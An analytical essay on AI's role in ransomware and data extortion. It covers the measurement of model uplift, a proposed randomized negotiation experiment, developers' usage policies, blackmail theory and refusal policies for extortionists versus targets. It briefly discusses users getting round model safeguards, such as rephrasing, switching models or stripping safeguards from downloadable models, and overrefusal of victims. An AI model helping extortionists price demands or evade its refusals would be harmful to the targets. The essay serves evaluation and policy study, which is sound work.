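The argument is weakest where it concludes that gangs have little reason to adopt AI. If a gang's problem is handling its victims and getting them to pay, the jobs it would most like to hand over are reading stolen files, setting a price for each victim and answering messages. Lyne and MacColl credit tailored demands and specialised labour with helping to build the business, and a model can make both cheaper. They also expect criminals to change their methods once existing ones become much less profitable, which may already be true of data theft, given how far payment rates have fallen.

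Uren writes that, in response to those falling payment rates, the gangs INC and Lynx use AI to break into more companies, while FulcrumSec uses it to get more from each one. He concludes that technically minded gangs use AI to hack and sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. The failures in Mexico and Ethiopia, together with JADEPUFFER, fit half of this claim, because a model is of little use in negotiations to someone who cannot take a payment or deliver a key. The other half is based on only two gangs. One, FulcrumSec, was less than a year old and had claimed only about 25 victims, so it is a poor example of an established operator.

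GuidePoint Security expects nearly the opposite, that AI will narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled gangs by giving the weaker ones fluent English and a professional manner. The two predictions are compatible if collecting money and bargaining are separate skills. A model seems to do little for an amateur who cannot collect payment. It could help most in a gang that has working decryption keys, a way to receive payments and a reputation for keeping its word, but leaves negotiation to junior members.

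## Uplift: how to measure what a model adds to extortion

Real extortion cases have no comparison group, so researchers have to create one to measure what a model contributes. *Uplift* is the difference a model makes to what a wrongdoer achieves, compared with the best help available without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as its main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. That caution makes sense for extortion, where a model could have negative uplift if it pushes too hard and drives away targets who would have paid.

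### Compared with what?

Suppose a novice with a search engine gets 10% of his targets to pay, or 20% with a model's help, while an experienced gang gets 30% either way. If experienced gangs carry out nine in ten attacks and novices the rest, the model raises the overall payment rate only from 28% to 29%, even though it doubles the novices' success rate. These figures are invented, but they show why a claim about uplift means little unless it specifies who is using the model and what else that person could have used.

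An experienced gang already has scripts, price lists and colleagues to consult. Many attackers rent their ransomware from a larger gang and leave the negotiating to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts the larger gang's cut at about 20% of the ransom. For these attackers, a model should be compared with the larger gang's negotiators. It might save them part of that cut without raising ransoms, although the cut also pays for the malware and the leak site.

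A newcomer working alone has none of this help. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that individuals and very small groups accounted for 17% of the cases its subsidiary Coveware handled in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the previous quarter. Some may be former gang members rather than novices.

### Four factors that multiply

Total income from ransoms is the number of extortionists, times the cases each one handles, times the share of targets who pay, times the average payment. A model can change any of these, and a gain in one can cancel a loss in another.

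Suppose a gang attacks 100 firms like the one in the worked example, and 30% of them pay 425,000 each. The gang collects 12.75 million. A firm that refuses loses 1,000,000, while a firm that pays loses the ransom plus 200,000.

| Change | Gang's income from ransoms | Targets' total losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.75 million | 88.75 million |
| Ransoms 10% higher | 14.0 million | 90.0 million |
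| Capacity for 150 targets | 19.1 million | 133.1 million |
| Ransoms 20% higher, but only 24% pay | 12.2 million | 93.0 million |

In the last row, the gang's ransoms are 20% larger but its income falls by 4%, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. An evaluator who looked only at the size of the ransoms would report an uplift of 20%.

The extra capacity is worth far more to the gang than the higher ransoms, but a model that only negotiates could not give most gangs that capacity. Murray and colleagues think a successful attack on a small business plausibly takes about ten person-days. The gang's side of a negotiation takes about four hours by the earlier estimate, and saving that half-day would let the gang handle about 5% more cases. A 50% increase would also require help with the hacking. A gang whose negotiators are already overwhelmed could gain more.

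In recent payment data, these factors moved in different directions. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 and the median payment rose by 368%, but a smaller share of victims paid and the gangs' total income hardly changed.

GuidePoint's clients followed a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Hinton reports that 18 clients negotiated in the third quarter of 2025 and half of them paid, an average of $240,000 each. A year later there were more negotiations and the average payment was 34% higher, but fewer clients paid, so the total fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million.

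The number of extortionists is the hardest factor to link to AI. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims and an increase in the number of active groups in the third quarter of 2026. Easier access to expertise through AI could be one reason, but some experts Murray and colleagues consulted argued that the main barrier to joining the business is not technical. The LockBit gang, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work without a gang, using old ransomware code that anyone can download.

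### Income is a poor measure of harm

In the last row of the table, more talks end without a deal, so the gang's income falls by about half a million and its targets lose an extra 4.3 million. A model that negotiates badly for an extortionist can therefore do more harm than one that negotiates well.

Even without breakdowns, ransoms are often the smaller part of the damage. For a small business, Murray and colleagues estimate that a successful attack leads to an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting victims who pay nothing, and $650,000 in recovery costs. At those averages, a model that raised every ransom by 10% would increase the total damage by about 2%, while one that led to 10% more attacks would increase it by 10%. In its 2026 survey of organisations of all sizes, Sophos found an average recovery cost of $1.7 million, excluding any ransom.

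This does not make ransoms unimportant, since income attracts new extortionists and pays for later attacks. An evaluator should report both figures.

### The SaferAI study

Murray and others at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, worked with outside co-authors to try to estimate how AI changes the harm from cybercrime. They wrote nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. For each, they calculated the harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, then asked experts how models of increasing ability would change them.

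The scenario most like the worked example involves gangs of about ten people that attack businesses with 75 to 250 employees, copying their data and encrypting their files. The study assumes ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed technically. The resulting damage is about $100 million a year.

Murray and colleagues used a baseline of 30% for the share of victims who pay, with a plausible range of 15% to 50%. They relied partly on Chainalysis's statement that around 30% of *negotiations* lead to payment, but applied the figure to every technically successful attack. Some victims never reply to the gang, so 30% may be too high. It is also out of date for the kind of victims Coveware sees, only 19% of whom paid in the second quarter of 2026, according to Veeam. Sophos (2026), however, puts the four-year average payment rate at roughly 50% for organisations whose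 data the attackers encrypted.

To estimate the effect of AI, the experts had to imagine models that could solve particular hacking problems. The problems came from two tests: Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the procedure. An expert assumes that a given problem is the hardest a model can solve more than nine times out of ten, then estimates how well a gang with full access to that model would do at each step of an attack.

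The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom gave estimates for the small-business scenario, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five characters, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. They also ran the small-business scenario with these characters for comparison. Simulated experts are appealing because they are fast. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also examines language models as substitutes for expert panels, reports that a three-round study with people typically takes three to four months.

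### Who judged that models add little?

Murray and colleagues report a consensus among simulated experts that a model would do almost nothing to make a victim pay. On this view, payment depends on the victim's finances, backups, insurance and policies, and established gangs already communicate well enough. The human experts disagreed about this step more than about most others.

Some of the human experts thought a model could find more damaging files and write more persuasively, particularly for gangs that do not speak English well. Others replied that whether a victim pays often depends on company policy, and that professional negotiators on the victim's side would easily outperform AI. The experts also disagreed about how AI would affect the size of ransoms. Sceptics pointed out that gangs already set their demands according to the victim's size, while others feared that AI would help gangs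 find crueller forms of pressure, such as threats to harm a hospital's patients.

The simulated experts' most likely estimate was that 34% of victims would pay if gangs used the best models of late 2025, and 30% if gangs used a model that could solve every problem in both tests. The likely ransom barely changed, from $627,000 to $625,000. But the estimates of the payment rate ranged from about 12% to over 60% in both cases, so they don't rule out a large effect in either direction.

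The agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence because a single model played all five characters, none of whom was a negotiator. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' answers varied less than the human experts' answers, and suggest that the characters may have been too similar. But for the steps that involve a probability, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. So the human experts' average estimate of the payment rate was probably close to the simulated one, even though the human experts disagreed with each other.

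The two groups differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

The simulated estimates are also fragile, as one result shows. They implied that late-2025 models would reduce the expected harm from ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder attackers at the ransom stage. Murray and colleagues think part of this reduction came from the method. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some of the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average.

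A more basic objection, which applies to both groups, is that the researchers asked what a model good at hacking would add, and hacking tests do not measure negotiation. An expert could believe that a skilled negotiating model would raise ransoms a lot and still give the same estimate for every hacking problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither test is ideal for this step. They used Cybench because its cryptography problems give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt files, which might affect the talks. They also write that uniformly low estimates across a test may be a sign that it is the wrong test.

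The human experts also said in their workshop that most abilities improved together in older models, so a model that was better at programming was usually better at negotiating too. They added that newer training methods can produce a model that is much better at science and programming but hardly any better at writing.

The judgement may still be right, and it fits what Meurs and colleagues found about backups. But it is an informed guess about negotiation, which the study did not test.

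### An experiment that could settle it

Data from before and after gangs adopted AI cannot replace an experiment. The ransom payment rate that Coveware reports fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later, just as gangs were beginning to use language models. Better backups and growing distrust of gangs are more plausible reasons for the fall than AI, but a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that AI makes victims less likely to pay.

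Researchers have already tested whether AI helps people with tasks related to chemical and biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several such studies, including ones with 8, 10, 30 and 57 participants. Negotiation is easier to test because it needs no laboratory or dangerous materials.

In a sound experiment, some participants would play extortionists and others would be paid to play targets. The researchers would randomly assign each pair to one of four conditions, or arms:

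| Arm | Extortionist's help | Target's help |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Scripts, a search engine and a colleague | Ordinary written guidance |
| Advisor | The same, plus a model that suggests moves | Ordinary written guidance |
| Delegate | A model negotiates for the extortionist | Ordinary written guidance |
| Help for both | The same as in the advisor arm | The same guidance, plus a model that suggests moves |

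Comparing the last arm with the advisor arm would show how much of the extortionist's gain a target can cancel by using a model too. Both novices and professional negotiators should play extortionists, with each group randomized separately, because the measured uplift may differ between them.

Each target would receive private information about what refusal would cost, whether the backups work and how far to trust the extortionist. The target's pay would depend on the result, so a bad deal would cost real money. Because the researchers set these stakes, they would know each target's reservation value, which is the most that target should pay. They could then tell a breakdown in bargaining from a sensible refusal, which nobody can do with records of real cases, and count the targets who overpaid.

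The main outcomes would be whether the target pays, how much, whether the talks break down and how long they take. The analysis should count each refusal as a payment of zero, because the average ransom among targets who pay can rise even when the extortionist earns less. Suppose ten targets would pay 200,000 and ten would pay 600,000. If a model's harsh tone drives away the first ten, the average among those who pay rises from 400,000 to 600,000, although nobody has paid more and the extortionist has lost 2 million.

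### How many negotiations?

Suppose 30% of targets pay without a model and the researchers want to detect a rise to 36%. By the usual standards, they would accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. The number of negotiations needed in each arm is then about

7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.06² ≈ 960.

The terms in the brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and 0.06 is the difference to detect. Four arms would need about 3,840 negotiations, far more than the 167 sessions with students in *PieArena*. With 50 negotiations per arm, researchers could reliably detect an effect only if the payment rate rose from 30% to about 57% or more. A study that small could report "no significant uplift" even if the model made extortion much more profitable.

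Other choices also affect the number:

| Design | Negotiations per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 30% to 40% | About 350 |
| Detect a rise from 30% to 36% | About 960 |
| The same, corrected for three comparisons | About 1,280 |
| Detect a rise from 20% to 24% | About 1,680 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for 2026, since only about one in five of Coveware's clients now pays. The researchers could set the stakes so that more targets pay, which would make an effect easier to detect but the cases less typical.

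Several rounds played by one person also provide less information than the same number played by different people, because a stubborn player tends to be stubborn every time. If each target played ten rounds and the correlation between rounds were 0.05, the number of negotiations needed would rise from 960 to about 1,390.

At one hour per negotiation and $20 for each player, paying the players for 3,840 negotiations would cost at most about $154,000. A large AI company or a government institute could afford that, but the results may arrive late. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that ethical review, the experiment itself and the analysis can take weeks to months, while AI systems change quickly.

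The researchers would also have to decide which version of a model to test. Testing one without safeguards shows what a determined extortionist could gain by getting round them, while the public version shows what an ordinary user would get. Murray and colleagues assumed full access but suggest that later studies could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker obtains that access.

### Simulated targets

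Language models could play the targets at a small fraction of the cost of human participants, and researchers could run thousands of negotiations overnight. This would be a good way to find obvious problems in the design and choose which models to test with people.

Using a model to play the target would be a poor way to estimate how much more people would pay. Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models gave in to pointless threats as often as to harmful ones, and Liang and Xu found that buyers' results depended heavily on which company had made the model. The measured uplift could therefore change with the model playing the target. Simulated targets may also be too similar to one another, as the simulated experts seem to have been, and an extortionist's income depends on the differences between targets.

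Researchers could check for this by running a few hundred of the same negotiations with people. The simulation results become more believable if simulated targets pay at similar rates to people and respond in the same way to changes in their backups and deadlines. Matching the average payment rate would not be enough, since the simulated targets could still respond quite differently to pressure.

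### Ethics and realism

Players should know that the threats are fictional, be able to stop at any time, and never face threats based on their own lives. Even a game can distress someone who has been through real extortion, so the researchers should describe it clearly before people sign up. People playing extortionists should use an invented company and get no help with hacking.

These protections also make the experiment less realistic, because a player who might lose $20 is under much less strain than a manager whose factory has stopped. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), acknowledges that safe tests cannot fully reproduce a real crisis and asks evaluators to state that limit alongside their scores.

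Help for targets is easier to test in real cases than help for extortionists. An incident-response firm could give a model to the negotiators on a random half of its cases, if the clients agreed and a person approved every message. Such a trial would involve real gangs and real losses without helping any extortionist. Few firms handle enough cases to detect a modest effect alone, so several would have to pool their results.

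A paper that listed the most successful prompts and arguments would serve as a manual for extortionists. Researchers could instead publish the design, the sample size and the effect in each arm, and share the transcripts only with people who have a good reason to check them. Even the finding that one model raises ransoms by 20% might attract criminals to it, so researchers should tell its developer before they publish. They should also publish results that show no uplift, because otherwise the danger will look greater than it is.

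### What developers test now

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if a model acquires them. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Version 3.1, dated April 2026, lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

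Google DeepMind (2026) calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. The threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors in direct human-AI interactions" in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company has run its manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of the framework's four main risk areas.

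A delegate that threatened targets by itself could fall under that description. An advisor that read a firm's accounts and told a human extortionist how much to demand probably would not, because the target would never interact with it. Extortion can also work without changing anyone's beliefs, as when a firm pays because it correctly understands that refusing would cost more. A test of manipulation could therefore miss a model that is good at choosing how much to demand, and a test of hacking ability would miss it too.

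Other tests measure whether a model will help. Kowal, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI asked models to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. Their paper, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), reports that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The test did not measure whether the models' arguments would have persuaded anyone.

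An estimate of uplift needs to include both how often the model agrees to help and how much its help raises the payment rate. If a model's help raises the payment rate from 30% to 36%, but the model agrees to help only one extortionist in ten, the average rate rises to 30.6%, assuming the other nine carry on without a model's help after a refusal. If they can rephrase the request or switch to a more compliant model, the rise will be closer to the full six percentage points.

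## What a model should refuse, and whom refusal would hurt

A company that wants its model to refuse extortionists has to decide which requests count as extortion. Ransomware is an easy case because breaking into a network and locking its files are crimes, whatever the criminal demands afterwards. Cases are harder when someone threatens to do something they have a right to do. Demand letters and strike threats also pressure people to pay to avoid something worse, and most of this pressure is legal.

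### The puzzle of blackmail

A person who knows a secret may usually publish it or keep it, and may ask anyone for money. But asking for money in exchange for silence is blackmail, which is a crime in every American state. *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2015) repeats the usual summary of the puzzle, that "two legal whites together make a black." *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* gives the example of someone who demands money from a celebrity to keep quiet about her adultery. Most people feel this should be a crime, even though the blackmailer is selling information, as people lawfully do every day.

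One answer to the puzzle of blackmail is that the threatened act was never acceptable. *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* describes this as the best solution, because it makes blackmail an ordinary case of extortion. But a journalist might publish the same story about the same celebrity and do nothing wrong. To distinguish the blackmailer from the journalist, the argument may have to rely on the blackmailer's intention to harm her, and many critics deny that intentions can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

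The legal scholar James Lindgren proposed that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to other people. A blackmailer with proof of a fraud could give it to the shareholders or a prosecutor, but he sells it to the fraudster and keeps the money. His theory explains this case well, but it is less convincing for a celebrity blackmailed over her private life, since nobody else has a claim to know about it.

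George Fletcher, another legal scholar, argued that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer keeps power over the victim after taking the money and can always come back for more. This describes data extortion well, since no victim can check that the gang has deleted its copy. Block cites Fletcher as an opponent in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Blackmail*. Block contrasts an offer to stay quiet with an offer not to kill someone's children, and he would punish only the second, because killing is illegal and gossip is not.

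According to *The Second Paradox of Blackmail*, jurists see blackmail when the person who has found out a secret proposes to keep quiet for money, but commonly treat the same bargain as lawful when the person with something to hide proposes it.

### Hard cases

English law avoids much of this dispute with a practical test. A demand backed by a threat is blackmail unless the person making it believes that they have reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat is a proper way to reinforce it. Applying the test means looking at how the threat relates to the demand, which a model can often judge from a draft.

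A demand letter before a lawsuit is normally acceptable, because the sender is threatening to ask a court for money he thinks he is owed. It is not acceptable for him to demand £2,000 for a broken fence by threatening to tell his neighbour's wife about an affair. He may have a good claim to the money, but the affair has nothing to do with the fence. Similarly, a real debt justifies a debt collector's threat to sue, but not a threat of violence or a campaign to shame the debtor in front of his employer.

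A worker who threatens to report his company's fraud unless it pays him is a blackmailer under most of these theories. Lindgren's theory explains why most clearly, since the worker is selling evidence that the defrauded people need. His position is different if the company has withheld his wages and he threatens to report that instead. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states based their laws, gives a defence to someone who honestly claims the money as compensation for the wrong he threatens to expose. A model could therefore help the worker claim his wages or report the fraud, but decline to write his offer of silence. It should also decline to write an offer from the employer to buy his silence. Who proposed the deal may matter legally, but either way it hides the fraud from the investors who were harmed.

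Union members who threaten to strike are using their own labour to seek better terms for it. By Nozick's comparison, the employer is better off because the workers exist, so the strike threat resembles a seller's refusal to sell. Courts have had more trouble with other kinds of collective pressure. In 1926 an English court upheld the conviction of Percy Denyer, a motor-trade association official who had offered to keep a garage off a boycott list for £250. The House of Lords rejected the court's reasoning in 1937 and accepted that an association could ask for a reasonable sum instead of imposing a boycott, if it was protecting its members' trade.

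A novelist may want a model to write a ransom note, and a police trainer may want it to play a hostage-taker. Theories of blackmail do not help with these requests because neither person is threatening anyone. The decision to refuse should depend on whether someone could use the text in a real extortion attempt. A believable scene needs an invented company and a frightening voice, but not a ransom calculated from a real company's accounts.

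### What the companies allow

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older.

| Company | Extortion | Threats | Exceptions that could matter here |
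|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned by name, along with fraud and phishing | Bans intimidation and "abusive debt collection" | Users can apply for adjusted safeguards in some cyber work |
| OpenAI | Named only as sextortion of minors | Bans "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" | Case-by-case approval for particular partners |
| Google | Not named, but covered by a ban on facilitating illegal activity | Bans intimidation | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or substantial public benefit |

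None of the three policies mentions helping targets of extortion. Targets can use the products like anyone else, but the policies contain no instruction for a model to make an effort to answer their requests. Google's exception for public benefit comes closest, but Google says only that it may apply the exception.

The policies are also too brief to settle the hard cases. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on threats would cover a lawyer's demand letter and a union's strike notice, though OpenAI surely does not intend that. Google's exception for artistic uses covers the novelist. OpenAI requires its approval for law-enforcement uses, so a police force would apparently need it to train officers with OpenAI's models. Anthropic forbids its customers to use Claude to make or suggest law-enforcement decisions, but a practice conversation involves no decision about a real suspect.

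Some rules restrict the target of extortion. Anthropic prohibits users from convincing people that they are talking to a human when they are not, so a firm could not have Claude pose as the firm's finance director when answering a gang. A service built on Claude to advise individual victims about their legal rights would need a qualified person to review the advice before victims received it. This review is sensible in ordinary legal work, but a victim with a deadline that night may not be able to wait for it.

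OpenAI and Anthropic also publish longer documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits any use of its models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms, such as acts of violence." Extortion that shut down a hospital could plausibly count, while a demand for $5,000 from a dentist might not. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

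Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists factors for it to weigh, including how likely harm is given the plausible reasons for a request, how severe the harm would be, whether the information is freely available, and whether Claude would cause the harm itself or help someone else cause it. Anthropic considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Similarly, a delegate that itself threatens a target does something worse than an advisor that explains how ransoms work. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as "an automatically safe choice."

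A company's written rules are a poor guide to what its model will do. In the persuasion test by Kowal and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro almost always agreed to argue for extreme causes, although Google bans content that facilitates violent extremism. The test did not cover extortion, and a model that refuses to praise terrorists might still help an extortionist draft a stern letter about stolen files.

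A test of extortion requests should use matched pairs, in which an extortionist and a target or trainer ask for help with the same task. Researchers would count both the extortionists the model helps and the innocent people it turns away, because a model that refused everybody would get a perfect score if they counted only the first.

### Four ways to decide whom to help

A developer could decide when a model should refuse based on who the user seems to be, what they ask for, or what the conversation reveals. The developer could also let the model answer most single requests and monitor each account for suspicious patterns.

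| Policy | Stops | Misses | Wrongly turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| By role | Extortionists who admit what they are | Extortionists who invent a better role | Researchers, and targets who never explain who they are |
| By task | Requests to write threats, price a demand or search stolen files for leverage | Tasks both sides need, such as translation | Novelists, trainers, and victims who want to know what a gang took |
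| By evidence | Users who reveal a crime in the conversation | Users who split the work into innocent pieces | Targets who paste in the gang's threats |
| By account | People who extort many targets | One-off cases, and gangs that spread their work around | Response firms that handle many cases |

Some users lie about their role, so a rule based on role alone mostly stops careless people. It may most hurt an honest target who asks a short question without saying who he is.

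Rules about tasks are harder to evade, because some tasks are of little use to a target, who rarely needs help writing the threat or working out the most they could be made to pay. Reading stolen files is less clear, because a gang does it to find leverage and a victim does it to learn whose medical records were taken and who has to be warned. A model could distinguish these purposes by the output the user wants, such as a list of affected patients for the victim or a ranking of documents by embarrassment for the gang.

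OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places translation in a "gray zone", along with modifying code and building websites, where only the context separates abuse from ordinary work. In extortion cases, the context can mislead. A target who asks for help will often paste in a countdown, a ransom figure and a list of stolen files, so the message may contain more threatening language than the gang's request for help writing a polite reply. A teenager who asks what to do about someone threatening to publish intimate pictures could set off several filters.

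Monitoring an account over time can reveal extortion that no single request would show. A victim negotiates once, while the user Anthropic caught in 2025 may have extorted 17 organisations in about a month. But an incident-response firm working for many victims produces almost the same pattern, and banning it in the middle of a case would leave its client without help. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated scans followed by manual checks of projects that look consistently suspicious, which give a reviewer a chance to distinguish such a firm from an extortionist.

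Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of violation, and it doesn't show how many extortionists remained or how many bans were mistakes. Each provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models, and OpenAI notes that a malicious user may turn to different models at different stages. Uren's account of FulcrumSec points to another gap, since a gang that pays for a model with its victim's stolen key appears in the records as the victim.

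### When is a suspicion strong enough?

Suppose a model's answer is worth *B* to an honest user and would do *H* of extra harm if the user is an extortionist. Let *p* be the probability that the user is an extortionist. Helping does more good than harm if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, that is, if *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*).

How likely it must be that the user is an extortionist before the model should refuse depends heavily on the task. If a summary of a ransom chat is worth 10,000 to a target and does 10,000 of harm in the hands of an extortionist, the model should help unless it thinks the user is more likely than not an extortionist. If a calculation of the highest ransom a named company would pay is worth 1,000 to an honest user and does 99,000 of harm in the hands of an extortionist, the model should refuse if it thinks the chance that the user is an extortionist is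 above 1%.

Filters also make mistakes, and when extortionists are rare, wrongful refusals can outnumber correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 requests for help with a ransom negotiation come from extortionists, a filter that stops 90% of the extortionists and 10% of everyone else refuses 45 extortionists and 95 other people. About two-thirds of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong. Nobody has published the real proportions, and a provider could estimate them better than outsiders could.

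This favours combining the policies. A model can refuse the few tasks that mainly serve an extortionist, whoever asks, even though some novelists will get a vaguer ransom note than they wanted. It should help with tasks that both sides need unless the conversation gives good reason to suspect the user, and the provider can watch for repeated cases. Firms that negotiate for victims could apply for verified access, much as Anthropic already allows for some security work. Verification should bring extra help, but users should not need it to get any help, because the victims whom response firms turn away would be the least able to prove who they are.

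### Help for targets only

One reason to treat the two sides differently is that the extortionist created the danger and can end it without anyone's help. He also usually has more practice at negotiating. Refusing to help either side would leave him with that advantage, and the effects of helping both would mostly cancel out, though the number of failed talks might change. Helping only targets can save them money and reduce the income that attracts new extortionists.

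A target also needs a lot of information that has little to do with bargaining. He may need to know how to preserve evidence and report the crime, whom the law requires him to notify, and what he would actually lose by refusing. A model can explain all of this without writing to the gang.

Whether the model should help him bluff is less clear. Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with." A Claude delegate that followed this rule could not tell a gang that a solvent firm was nearly bankrupt. Claude might be able to help with that bluff as an advisor, because Anthropic applies these honesty rules to Claude's own assertions and leaves help with a user's deceptions to Claude's judgement about harm.

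#### What the other side can learn

Advice meant for one side can also help the other. For example, an extortionist who asks how targets should respond to a threat learns what responses to expect and can prepare for them.

How much it matters that an extortionist can get the same advice depends on whether the advice still works once the extortionist knows it. A firm that learns that nobody can verify the deletion of data should offer less for a promise to delete it, even if the gang knows this too. The firm should also offer less if it has working backups, or if it has a legal duty to notify customers that would remain even if it bought the gang's silence, and the gang's knowing about these doesn't change that. But if a gang heard about a secret flaw in its encryption, it would repair the flaw. Models can give anyone the advice that still works when the gang knows it, while responders keep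 flaws like this secret.

Rehearsal deserves more caution. A manager may want to practise with a model that plays the gang, but an extortionist could ask the model to play the manager and try out threats on it until one worked. A model can reasonably refuse to imitate a real, named target when the user is testing ways to frighten that target.

#### What a false target gains

Anyone can claim to be a victim, but an extortionist who does so under a rule that favours victims gets advice meant for a victim, such as how to work out the most he can pay and how to check the gang's claims. This helps him much less than a suggested price for his next demand would. He is at less of a disadvantage on tasks that both sides need, such as summarising a chat, because the summary is equally useful to either side.

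An extortionist can get some help by pretending to be a target, and the developer has to decide whether to prevent this by refusing tasks that both sides need. For most of these tasks, such as translation or summarizing, refusal would hurt targets more than the extortionist, because he has other ways to get them done.

#### What happens to the money

Every ransom helps pay for the next attack, so a model that makes paying easier might harm people outside the conversation. In the earlier example of 100 firms, 30 paid 425,000 each and the gang collected 12.75 million. If the model's advice lowered the price by 20% and the same 30 firms paid, the gang would collect 10.2 million. But if the lower price and the model's patient guidance persuaded 38 firms to pay, the gang would collect 12.9 million, slightly more than before, even though each payment was smaller.

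Kidnap insurers deal with this problem by considering their other clients. A model that advises thousands of targets is in a similar position, but each target expects advice in his own interest and would be right to object if the model secretly sacrificed him to protect strangers. These interests conflict less than they appear to, because an accurate account of broken promises and repeat demands gives many targets a selfish reason not to pay. Jackson describes how victims who pay the Medusa gang may then hear from someone who claims that a negotiator stole the money and asks for another payment for the real decryption key. A target who knows this beforehand will value the deal less.

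In the cases that remain, where paying is the target's best option, refusing to help would mostly make him pay more. A model should still refuse to help him break the law, for instance by hiding a payment to a group under sanctions. It should also refuse to help him conceal a breach from customers he has a duty to warn, since they are targets too. Rules against paying should come from legislatures, which can apply them to everyone and announce them before an attack.

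#### Bad help

Poor advice can also hurt a target. The negotiators Jackson interviewed avoid telling attackers outright that no money is coming, and they fear that a chatbot would encourage targets to say so. A model should therefore label its guesses. But when no experienced person is available to check the model's draft, the alternative is usually a draft the target writes in a panic.

### If free models will help anyway

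Anyone can download a capable model, remove its safeguards and run it at home, where no provider can refuse their requests or monitor their account. The TITAN gang says it already uses its own computers. This doesn't necessarily mean that refusal only inconveniences honest people.

That would follow if the free model were just as good, as cheap and as quick to set up. If the best model would raise the share of targets who pay from 30% to 36%, and a free one would raise it to 34%, refusal would prevent a third of the increase. Over 100 attacks with a ransom of 425,000 each, that means two fewer payments, or 850,000. In the formula above, *H* is the extra harm compared with what the extortionist could do otherwise. A better free model lowers *H* and makes refusal harder to justify, but *H* reaches zero only when the free model is a full substitute.

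The size of that gap in negotiating skill is uncertain. GPT-5 beat the newer GPT-5.2 at haggling in *PieArena*, so an older free model may bargain nearly as well as the newest commercial one. Cost also does little to stop a gang that collects hundreds of thousands from one victim. Cost and effort matter more to a beginner, who has to find the hardware, install the model and judge its advice before he has earned anything. Some extortionists, including the Claude Code user and apparently FulcrumSec, have chosen commercial models even when free ones existed.

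Refusal can also make extortion harder to detect, because an extortionist whom a provider turns away may move to a model that nobody monitors. Anthropic could describe the 17 cases only because the user had stayed on its service. This is a reason to investigate a suspicious account before closing it, provided the model gives no useful help in the meantime, such as writing ransom notes.

When commercial models refuse to help, a gang can switch to a free model more easily than its target can. The gang can spend a week setting one up and then use it for a year. A manager who finds his files locked on a Friday night could in principle use a free model too, but he will open whichever chatbot he already has.
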